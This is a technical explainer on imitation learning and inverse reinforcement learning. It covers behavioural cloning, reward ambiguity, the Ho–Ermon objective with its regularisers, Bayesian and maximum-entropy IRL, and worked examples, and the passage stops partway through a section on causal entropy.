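# Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning: how regularisers and comparison data determine what is learned

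## Learning from demonstrations: copying actions and inferring rewards

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from recordings of someone who already does it well. The source of the recordings is called the expert, even when it is another program, and the policy being trained is called the learner. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to try to infer the expert's goal. It represents that goal as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number, higher for better actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes imitation learning as learning "how" an expert solves a task, and inverse reinforcement learning as learning "why" the expert behaves that way.

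Engineers and economists studied the second question before machine learning researchers did. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from its optimal controller. Labour economists want to know what workers value when they choose between job offers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard economic model of such choices is the same as a widely used version of inverse reinforcement learning.

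Demonstrations alone don't determine what a learner should take from them. A driving log records what one driver did on the roads they took. It doesn't determine what to do elsewhere, and many different aims could have produced the same driving. Every method therefore has to add a preference for some rewards or policies over others, or a choice of which other behaviour to compare with the expert's. These additions greatly affect what is learned.

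### The vocabulary, with a car on a road

If a computer records the camera image and steering wheel angle ten times a second while a person drives for an hour, it collects 36,000 examples of a situation paired with the driver's response.

The standard way to write down such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (where the car sits in its lane, its heading and speed, the shape of the road ahead), a set of actions a (the steering angles), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A single camera image doesn't quite meet this condition because it doesn't show speed, but people use it as the state anyway. The process also has a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards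 that arrive later.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, and the discounted return of that trajectory is

r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π after that, so

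Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V^π(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state, which comes to the same thing as always picking an action with the highest Q-value. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes r as given and looks for an optimal π.

One more object does a lot of work later on. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, discounted over time:

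ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the whole thing sum to one, so ρ_π is a probability distribution. The driver's occupancy, ρ_E, has most of its weight on "middle of the lane, wheel nearly straight", some on bends, and next to nothing on "two wheels on the verge". The reason to care about it is that the expected return of π equals

Σ ρ_π(s,a) · r(s,a) / (1 − γ),

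with the sum over all pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy earn the same return under every reward whatsoever.

### Copying the actions

The obvious way to learn from 36,000 pairs of situation and response is supervised learning. Behavioural cloning fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. The usual version, given in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020), maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the expert's state-action pairs. It uses no reward, and the learner never has to drive during training.

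With plenty of data, cloning by maximum likelihood is the same as minimising a KL divergence. The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes it. Let π_E be the expert's policy and π the learner's. The average of KL(π_E(·|s)‖π(·|s)) over the expert's states is the average of log π_E(a|s) minus the average of log π(a|s), where both averages are over the expert's states and actions. Only the second term depends on the learner, so minimising the divergence maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. Cloning therefore brings the learner's choices close to the expert's in the states the expert visited, but not necessarily in other states.

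Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon, learned by copying a human driver. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes a version that took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels as input and used the person's current steering direction as the target. After training on five minutes of human driving at about 4 miles per hour, it could drive by itself at up to 20. But a person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, so the network would get no examples of what to do once the van had drifted. Pomerleau had already anticipated in *ALVINN* (1988), when he was still training on simulated road scenes, that the network would need examples of recovery as well as accurate driving.

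He generated the missing data artificially. Software made 14 extra versions of each camera image, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, and calculated for each one the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. This worked well, but it required knowing exactly where the camera sat relative to the ground and a simple model of steering, and most tasks have no equivalent.

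Without such a trick, small errors can compound. Suppose the cloned policy steers wrongly on 1 step in 1,000 in the states the driver visited. In the worst case, a single mistake puts the car somewhere the data don't cover, and it steers wrongly on every step after that. The chance that step t is wrong is then 1 − 0.999^t, which adds up to about 4.9 wrong steps in a drive of 100 steps and about 18.8 in a drive of 200, so doubling the drive nearly quadruples the errors. If the car returned to the middle of the lane after each mistake, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

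*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) turned this into a general bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) states the bound for a task where each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the expert's states. The learner's total penalty over T steps then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. No bound can improve on the T² in general, because in some problems the extra penalty does grow at that rate. The underlying mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts is called covariate shift.

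How much harm this does depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Suppose the expert could take over after any one wrong action and recover at an extra cost of at most u. Ross and colleagues show that a policy with error rate ε then incurs at most uTε extra cost, which is linear in T when u is a modest constant. However, ε must now be the error rate on the states the *learner* visits, which cloning neither measures nor controls. Their algorithm, DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), targets this error rate directly. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner visited, and the learner is retrained on the old and new data together. This requires an expert who is available during training. The quadratic bound is also only a worst case, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that practitioners often find plain cloning good enough. Proofs and experiments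 later in this report address how often reward learning beats it.

The learner could practise in those unfamiliar states without an expert, but it needs a way to grade its actions there, and the log of demonstrations contains no rewards. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) argues that, in driving, this kind of practice requires an explicit or implicit reward because the learner will reach states for which the log has no action to compare with.

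### Asking for the reward instead

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of finding the reward function that observed behaviour optimises, given that the behaviour is optimal in a Markov decision process. A solution could help an apprentice acquire a skill, or help a scientist find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Two of their three algorithms assume that the expert's entire policy is known. The third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is the realistic case.

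The trouble is that "the expert is optimal" is a very weak clue. In terms of occupancy measures, it means

Σ ρ_E(s,a) · r(s,a) ≥ Σ ρ_π(s,a) · r(s,a) for every policy π.

If r is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and the condition holds. Every policy then earns a return of zero, so the careful driver is optimal, and so is a driver who steers into a tree. A constant reward c at every step has the same problem, since every policy earns c/(1 − γ). More driving data doesn't help, because the zero reward fits even an infinitely long log of any driver.

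Looking at the expert's decisions one at a time doesn't help either. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* use the equation for Q above to show that if the reward depends only on the state, the immediate reward is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. The expert's action must then lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. If the reward is zero everywhere, all values are zero, so this requirement always holds with equality.

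Even with constant rewards excluded by hand, far too many rewards would still make the driver's behaviour optimal. For example, the *lane reward* is 1 whenever the car is in its lane and 0 otherwise. The *copying reward* is 1 for turning the wheel exactly as the driver turns it in that state and 0 for anything else. Cao and colleagues mention a reward of this second kind as one of the pathological solutions, but nothing in the condition forbids it. A driver who always stays in lane and always steers the same way in the same state is optimal under both rewards. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. The discussion of transfer returns to exactly which rewards a given behaviour leaves open.

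### Why the ambiguity sometimes doesn't matter

Whether this is a problem depends on what the reward is for. If the goal is to reproduce the recorded driver's behaviour in the same car on the same sort of road, the copying reward is enough, because maximising it gives back the driver's steering exactly.

Whether the reward is for staying in the lane or for copying the driver's wheel movements matters when it is reused in a different car. If the new car's steering is twice as sensitive, a policy trained on the lane reward will learn gentler wheel movements, since those keep the car in its lane, whereas one trained on the copying reward will reproduce the old movements and swerve off the road. A log from the old car could not have distinguished the two rewards if the driver was optimal under both. A cloned policy would also swerve off the road, because it has learned the old movements but not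 what they were for.

ALVINN is a real example of a system that copied actions without learning their purpose. Pomerleau trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch on the right, and it drove that road without difficulty. When it drove back the other way, it swerved from side to side because it had learned to steer mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

Learning from demonstrations has two goals, reproducing the expert's behaviour and recovering a reward that can be used elsewhere, and a method can fully achieve the first without making any progress on the second. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows this clearly. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, with unknown weights. For a car, the features might be its speed, its lane and its distance from other traffic.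 Any policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, so a learner whose totals match the expert's earns the same return whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do as well as the expert under the expert's own reward without identifying that reward, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover it.

This would be no use to economists, who want the reward so they can predict what people will do after a change, such as a new regulation. Cao and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting the specific reward rather than any reward that fits.

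### Picking one reward anyway

An algorithm has to return a reward, so it needs a rule for choosing among the ones that fit. Ng and Russell picked the reward that separates the expert's policy most sharply from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, which doesn't separate the expert's policy from any other. They could solve the resulting problem efficiently by linear programming. They also started by assuming that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out the copying reward because it depends on the action.

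This is a sensible heuristic, but nothing in a driving log makes the reward with the widest gap more likely to be the driver's actual reward. The rule also needs some limit on the size of the reward. Multiplying a reward by ten makes every gap ten times as wide, so without a limit there is no widest gap.

Most such limits and penalties on the reward are convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with x². Convex functions are useful in practice because any point that is lowest among its neighbours is also lowest overall.

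Other additions act on the policy. The most common is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a policy in state s, it is H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions. A driver who always holds the wheel at one angle in a given state has entropy 0 there, and one who picks between two angles with equal probability has entropy log 2, or about 0.69. Cao and colleagues note that under a plain reward, an optimal agent typically uses a single action in each state. Human drivers vary more than that, and rewarding the expert for entropy is one way to account for the variation.

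## The common objective and the choices it leaves open

Most methods that add a penalty or a comparison to the demonstrations solve versions of one problem. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state it in terms of costs, which are negative rewards. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, write it with rewards:

max over r, min over π of L(π, r) = E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

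E_E[r] is the expert's average reward, Σ ρ_E(s,a) · r(s,a), and E_π[r] is the same sum for the learner. H(π) is the learner's causal entropy, the discounted average entropy of its action choices given the current state. The last term, ψ(r), is a convex penalty on the reward. It can also impose a hard limit if it is zero for rewards inside the limit and infinite for rewards outside it.

For a given reward, the minimum over π picks the policy with the largest total of reward and entropy. The maximum over r then picks the reward for which the expert's shortfall from that total, plus the penalty, is smallest.

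### A two-action example

An example problem has one state and two actions, A and B, which both lead back to that state. The expert chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%. With only one state, an occupancy measure is the pair of action probabilities, so ρ_E = (0.8, 0.2).

We leave out ψ for now. If both actions have reward zero, the learner can only gain entropy, so its best policy is 50/50 and L is −log 2, or about −0.69. In general, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If A's reward exceeds B's by log 4, about 1.39, the policy's odds are 4 to 1, the same as the expert's, and L rises to about −0.50. No reward gives a higher L, because the learner can always copy the expert, which makes L equal to minus the expert's entropy.

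The entropy term therefore rules out the zero reward, which passed every test for an optimal expert. Under the zero reward, a learner gains nothing from either action and so chooses at random, which this expert doesn't do. Some ambiguity remains, because adding 5 to the rewards of both actions leaves L unchanged.

### From a penalty on rewards to a distance between behaviours

Ho and Ermon's main theoretical result, Proposition 3.2, concerns the policy obtained by inferring a reward from this objective and then training a learner on that reward. The proof describes policies by their occupancy measures because the problem is much easier to analyse in that form.

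Expected reward is linear in the occupancy ρ, so an occupancy halfway between two others has a return exactly halfway between theirs. Averaging two policies action by action does not guarantee this, because changing how the car steers also changes which parts of the road it reaches.

The valid occupancies also form a convex set. A non-negative ρ is valid when it satisfies, for every state s,

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) · ρ(s′,a′),

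where p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. In words, the time spent in a state equals the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. These conditions are all linear, so any average of two valid occupancies is valid. There is a concrete way to produce the halfway point as well: toss a coin at the start and follow one policy or the other for the whole run.

Nothing is lost by working with occupancies, because each one gives back its policy:

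π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s,a′)

The division fails only in states that the policy never reaches, and the objective doesn't depend on what the policy would do there.

Ho and Ermon then show that causal entropy, written as a function of ρ, is strictly concave. A mixture of two different occupancies always has more entropy than the average of the two. This makes L convex in ρ, because it contains a linear term and minus the entropy. It is concave in r, because r enters through linear terms and minus a convex penalty. For functions of this shape over a closed and bounded convex set of occupancies, a standard minimax theorem says that the order doesn't matter:

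max over r, min over π of L = min over π, max over r of L

With the policy now on the outside, the inner problem is to find the best reward against a given policy. Entropy doesn't depend on r, so what remains is

max over r of Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)(s,a) · r(s,a) − ψ(r).

This is by definition the convex conjugate of ψ at the point ρ_E − ρ_π, written ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π). The whole problem becomes

min over π of ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π).

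The last step is to check that training on the inferred reward returns this policy. The reward that solves the max-min problem and the policy that solves the min-max problem form a saddle point, so the policy minimises L when that reward is fixed. Because the entropy is strictly concave, it is the only policy that does. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also attributes the solution's uniqueness to the entropy term. Without that term, an inferred reward could have several optimal policies, some of them very different from the expert's.

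Choosing a penalty on rewards therefore amounts to choosing a distance, ψ*, between behaviours. ψ* is the largest value, over all rewards, of the expert's advantage over the learner minus the penalty on that reward. The heavier the penalty, the less a small difference in behaviour increases ψ*. ψ* is a distance only in a loose sense, since it need not be symmetric.

In the two-action problem with ψ(r) = ½(r(A)² + r(B)²), the conjugate is half the squared distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. The learner then chooses A about 60% of the time, between the expert's 80% and the 50% that maximises entropy. The corresponding reward is about +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B.

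The proposition assumes finite sets of states and actions, and a search over all reward functions. When the reward is a neural network, ψ may still be convex in the reward, but training optimises the network's weights, and the objective is generally not concave in those weights. The proposition then identifies the solution but does not guarantee that training will find it.

### Exact matching and its failure on finite data

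A constant ψ penalises large rewards no more than small ones. Scaling up the reward can then turn even the smallest difference in occupancy into an unlimited advantage for the expert. ψ* is therefore infinite unless ρ_π equals ρ_E, so the learner has to match the expert's occupancy exactly.

Ho and Ermon also interpret this case as maximising entropy subject to one constraint for each state-action pair, ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a). The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of those constraints. Older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms solve this problem by repeatedly raising the reward where the expert's occupancy exceeds the learner's, lowering it where the learner's is higher, and then solving for the best policy again. These algorithms need so much computation because each round involves solving an entire reinforcement learning problem.

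Exact matching is useless with a real log. A camera with ALVINN's 30 by 32 pixels could produce about 10²⁸⁹ different images even if each pixel were only black or white, and an hour of driving supplies 36,000. Nearly every entry of the estimated ρ_E is therefore zero. Exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting any of those state-action pairs, merely because the driver didn't visit them during that hour.

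Often no policy could match the log exactly. If a driving log contains one traffic light and it was red, matching the log requires the light to be red every time, but the policy can't control the light.

The same thing happens with two actions. A log of ten choices by the 80/20 expert contains no B about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A policy that matches that log never chooses B, which under an entropy bonus requires an infinite gap between the two rewards.

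A useful ψ therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, so Ho and Ermon choose penalties whose conjugates grow gradually with the difference. But if the rewards are so restricted that A and B must have the same value, the learner stays at 50/50 whatever the expert does. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* explains that, in general, the learner gets all its information about the expert through the reward, and a class of rewards that is too small loses part of it.

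### Penalties as prior beliefs

There is another way to read ψ, as a statement about which rewards are plausible before anyone looks at the demonstrations. It comes from solving the inner minimisation for a fixed reward. The solution is the soft-optimal policy

π_r(a|s) = exp(Q_r(s,a) − V_r(s)),

where Q_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V_r(s′)] and V_r(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_r(s,a). These are the soft versions of the Q-function and value, which count entropy as well as reward.

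Taking logs gives log π_r(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V_r(s′)] − V_r(s). Averaged over the expert's occupancy, the value terms cancel from one step to the next until only the starting state is left:

E_E[log π_r(a|s)] = E_E[r] − (1 − γ) · E[V_r(s₀)]

The last term is the most reward plus entropy that any policy can collect, scaled by 1 − γ, and this is exactly what the inner minimisation subtracts. Inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy term therefore maximises

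E_E[log π_r(a|s)] − ψ(r),

the log-likelihood of the expert's actions minus a penalty. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the equivalence for rewards that are weighted sums of features, by showing that the two problems have the same gradient. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) reaches it through duality. The primer adds a caveat: with γ below 1, later actions count for less, so the "likelihood" isn't a proper probability of the data.

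This formula also shows how close the method is to behavioural cloning, which maximises the same average over all policies. Inverse reinforcement learning considers only policies that are soft-optimal for a permitted reward. But any policy that gives every action nonzero probability is soft-optimal for the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s), because the value is then zero everywhere. With unlimited data, no penalty and no limit on the reward, the two methods therefore agree in the states the expert visits. Any advantage over cloning must come from the penalties, the class of rewards, or using the environment to make up for limited data.

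By Bayes' rule, the log posterior probability of a reward is its log-likelihood plus its log prior, up to a constant. The best reward is therefore the most probable one given the data if ψ(r) is set to −log P(r) divided by the number of recorded decisions. The division is needed because the objective averages over those decisions. A Gaussian prior gives a squared penalty, a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, gives a penalty on absolute size, and a uniform prior over a range gives a hard limit. The prior matters less as the number of recorded decisions grows.

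In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir handle the ambiguity of rewards by keeping the whole posterior over rewards instead of picking a single reward. They assume that the expert picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α · Q*(s,a)), where Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-function, without entropy, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. This model differs from the soft-optimal one, but the two coincide in the two-action problem when α is 1, because neither action affects what comes next.

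They suggest priors that encode the structure of each problem. For planning problems, where only a few goal states matter, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range. For an adventure game, in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbours. The prior with two peaks is valid in Bayesian inference, but Proposition 3.2 doesn't cover it because its −log isn't convex.

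Computing the posterior is the hard part. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm takes a random walk over a grid of possible rewards, accepting or rejecting each step so that it visits rewards in proportion to their probability. It stores the current optimal policy and updates it only when a step makes another action better. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect experts, it recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's method. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation needed by sampling Q-values, since calculating a reward from Q-values takes far less computation than the reverse.

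A learner with a posterior over rewards must still choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. They favour the mean over the most probable reward, which may not be representative when the posterior has several peaks.

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) gives a counterexample to averaging rewards over the posterior. It uses a chain of five states with rewards 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, where one action tends to move right and the other always returns to the left end. The optimal policy is to head right in every state, as the expert does in the data. Even with the prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy under the posterior average is to stay at the left end, while the most probable reward gives the correct policy.

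The two results are consistent. The average is best for someone who accepts the posterior, including its assumption that the expert may often err. Choi and Kim judge the policy by whether it agrees with an expert who didn't.

They also tested both estimates on grid worlds, using the correct prior and ten demonstrations of 50 steps. On a 24 by 24 grid with 36 unknown reward weights, the two estimates were almost equally far from the true weights (0.86 for the average and 0.83 for the most probable reward), but the policies from the average lost 2.21 in value, while those from the most probable reward lost 0.16. In the other three settings where they could run both, the average also did worse, but only slightly, and sampling error may explain part of the gap.

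In the same experiment, a smaller error in the reward weights didn't always mean better behaviour. Maximum-margin planning recovered the weights nearly as accurately, with an error of 0.85, but lost 10.74 in value. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning had a weight error of 6.05 but lost only 0.33. Some of that weight error is just a difference in scale, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal.

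Choi and Kim show that several older algorithms also return the most probable reward for some prior and some measure of fit to the data. Maximum-margin planning corresponds to a Gaussian prior, while maximum entropy and Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories correspond to uniform priors. Ramachandran and Amir matched a Laplacian prior to a different Ng and Russell method, which assumes a fully known policy and penalises the absolute size of the rewards.

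### The choices, method by method

The objective leaves five choices open: which rewards to allow and how to penalise them, how to penalise the policy, what behaviour to compare with the expert's, which part of the behaviour to compare, and how to solve the resulting problem. The "comparison" is whatever fills the role of ρ_π in the reward's side of the problem. In the formula it is the learner's behaviour, but some methods use something else.

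DemoDICE, a 2022 algorithm, learns without further access to the environment. According to *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026), it uses a second, imperfect set of recordings and penalises the learner for departing from them. Preference methods learn from pairs of outputs that people have ranked, so they compare the preferred output with the one people liked less.

| Family | Reward class and penalty | Policy penalty | Comparison data | What is compared | Solution method |
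|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Weighted sum of features, weights of limited size | None | Other policies, such as the best one for each earlier reward | Values or feature totals | Linear or quadratic programming, with repeated planning |
| Maximum entropy | Weighted sum of features, often no penalty | Causal entropy | Soft-optimal policy for the current reward | Feature totals | Gradient ascent on the reward, with planning at each step |
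| Bayesian | Any reward, ψ = −log prior | None; the likelihood allows for mistakes | Other actions available in the recorded states | Actions, through their Q-values | Sampling, or gradient ascent on the posterior |
| Adversarial | Neural network, penalty derived from a classifier's loss | Entropy, sometimes with weight zero | Learner's current samples | State-action pairs or transitions | Alternating updates of reward and policy |
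| Q-function | Any reward, penalty averaged over expert data | Entropy | Policy implied by the current Q-function | State-action pairs | One maximisation over Q |
| Stored-data matching (DemoDICE) | Log ratio of expert to stored frequencies | KL divergence from the stored behaviour | Stored, imperfect recordings | State-action pairs | Convex dual problem |
| Preference | Usually a neural network | KL divergence from a reference policy | Outputs ranked lower | Whole trajectories or responses | Reward fitting, then reinforcement learning; or direct policy fitting |

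The fourth column of choices, what to compare, depends partly on what the recordings contain. If they log states and actions, a method can compare both. A video shows only how one state follows another, so a method has to compare transitions (s, s′) and infer which actions produce them. Comparing feature totals is coarser still, because it treats two drivers with the same average speed and lane position as identical even if they brake very differently.

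The last column affects more than computing time. Because L is concave in r and convex in ρ, it is reasonable to alternate small improvements to each, as adversarial methods do. Garg and colleagues avoid the alternation. Any Q-function determines both the soft-optimal policy and the reward, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)], so they can search over Q alone. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) finds that the penalties can also help the alternating approach converge faster than the usual inverse square root of the sample size. That guarantee concerns the solution of the penalised problem, which can differ from the expert, as the learner at 60% did.

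### Methods that fit loosely

Maximum-margin methods have no entropy term, so the uniqueness argument doesn't apply to them. Ho and Ermon recover the maximum-margin methods that have a bounded reward class as a limiting case, because the entropy term becomes negligible as the allowed rewards grow. The size of the required margin is a convention, since changing it only rescales the reward weights (*Learning from Failures*, 2025).

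The Bayesian approach fits the objective only when it returns the most probable reward. Sampling the posterior produces a distribution over rewards, which no saddle point describes.

Preference methods depart further from the common objective. The usual model gives the probability that someone prefers one response to another as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting this model involves no learner, so minimisation over π can only come after the reward is finished. It also needs no expert, since the preferred response only has to be better than the other one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, nevertheless count these methods as inverse reinforcement learning because they infer an objective from human feedback. The methods also fit the table, because the rejected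 responses help determine the reward.

Recent surveys divide the field differently. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis first separate recordings that include actions from those that don't, give inverse reinforcement learning its own category, and then sort mostly by type of algorithm. They put Ho and Ermon's adversarial method in a different category from inverse reinforcement learning, even though Ho and Ermon derived it from the inverse reinforcement learning objective. Sun and van der Schaar sort problems by whether the environment, a reward and demonstrations are available, and they list behavioural cloning as an example in four of their seven settings.

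Those arrangements help someone decide which algorithms they can run. They are less helpful for predicting what an algorithm will learn, because penalties and comparison data can differ between methods in the same category and match between methods in different ones.

### Holding the comparison still

In the full objective, the reward and the learner change together, which makes it hard to see what a penalty does by itself. For a smooth ψ, *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives the condition that the best reward against a particular policy satisfies:

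∇ψ(r) = ρ_E − ρ_π

If the learner matches the expert, the right-hand side is zero and the best reward is the one that minimises ψ. For most penalties on the reward's size, that reward is zero everywhere. If the entropy term prevents the learner from matching the expert, the reward depends on the strengths of both the entropy term and ψ, as the ±0.2 does in the two-action problem.

Fixing the comparison separates the two effects. Keep the expert at 80/20 and set the comparison μ to 50/50, which is how a learner with no reward and an entropy bonus would behave. The difference ρ_E − μ is then +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, and the best reward solves

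max over r of 0.3 · r(A) − 0.3 · r(B) − ψ(r).

If ψ is constant, there is no best reward, just as Ng and Russell's rule had no widest gap without a limit on the size of the rewards. With any other penalty, the learned reward depends only on ψ.

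## Entropy and other penalties on the policy

The common objective also includes a penalty on the policy, which so far has been causal entropy. The case for entropy began with *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which aimed to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It described each route by features such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and required the model's average features to equal the drivers'. As Abbeel and Ng had shown, the model then earns the same return as the drivers under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

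But many different distributions over routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, because any other would favour some routes over others for reasons that have nothing to do with the features.

### From matched averages to a reward

Let f(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and f_E their average over the expert's trajectories. The problem is to choose probabilities P(τ) that maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f_E and Σ P(τ) = 1. With Lagrange multipliers θ for the features and c for the total, setting the derivative for each P(τ) to zero gives

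−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + c = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)).

The multipliers are now the reward weights, and θ·f(τ) is the trajectory's return. Two trajectories with the same return are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still starts from this formula.

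To find θ, take the average log-likelihood of the recorded routes, θ·f_E − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z is the model's own average features, so the gradient is

f_E − Σ P(τ) f(τ).

If the drivers use more interstate than the model does, the weight on interstate miles goes up. In the two-action problem, let the only feature be "chose A", with a weight that starts at zero. The model chooses A 50% of the time and the expert 80%, so a step of size 1 raises the weight to 0.3. The model now chooses A 57% of the time, and the next step raises the weight to 0.53. The steps keep shrinking as the weight approaches log 4, the gap found earlier.

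The sum over routes is hard to compute directly because twenty junctions with three exits each already give about 3.5 billion routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes over the road network. The backward pass starts from the destination and, for each state, sums the exponentiated returns of all onward routes. An action's probability is its share of that sum. The forward pass starts from the driver's origin and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the model's average features.

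The logarithm of the backward total is the soft value V_r(s) introduced earlier. The backward pass is therefore soft value iteration, the usual procedure for solving a decision process except that log Σ exp replaces the maximum over actions. The algorithm runs soft value iteration for the current reward, follows the resulting policy forward, and moves the weights along the gradient, repeating these steps until the features match. The same steps work for a neural network reward if its gradient replaces the features. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the feature-matching justification no longer applies in that case, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

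Soft values also reflect how many good options lie ahead. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination. One splits off at the first fork, and the other two share a road before they separate. Ramachandran and Amir's model uses ordinary Q-values, which are equal for the two branches at the first fork, so drivers take the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. In the maximum-entropy model, the shared road's soft value is higher by log 2, so drivers take that road two thirds of the time and each route one third of the time.

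Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403, with the origin and destination given. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. The figure was 77.7% for the best version of the action-based model, 75.3% for maximum-margin planning, and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

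The gain over the action-based model is small for each model's single best guess but larger for the probabilities. The average log-probability of a real route was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-based model, so the typical real route was nearly three times as likely under maximum entropy. However, the maximum-entropy model was trained only over a limited set of reasonably good routes, which saved time and excluded routes that went round in circles.

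### Why random transitions need causal entropy

On a road map, turning left always leads to the same street. When transitions are random, a trajectory depends on luck as well as choice, and its total entropy is the sum of two parts:

entropy of the trajectory = entropy of the transitions + causal entropy of the actions.

Maximising the total therefore favours actions merely because their results are unpredictable. The 2008 paper handled randomness approximately, by multiplying exp(θ·f(τ)) by the probability of the transitions along the route, on the assumption that randomness had only a limited effect on behaviour.

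*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how this approximation fails, using the example of a risky shortcut that reaches the goal half the time. Suppose a long, safe road is worth 1, and the shortcut is worth 3 if it works and −100 if it doesn't. Under the approximation, the successful shortcut has weight ½·e³, or about 10, the safe road has weight e, or about 2.7, and the failed shortcut has almost no weight. The model therefore predicts that drivers take the shortcut 79% of the time and that it works nearly every time, though no driver can make it work more than half the time. In effect, the approximation lets a driver choose the successful outcome for a penalty of log 2, about 0.69 units of reward.

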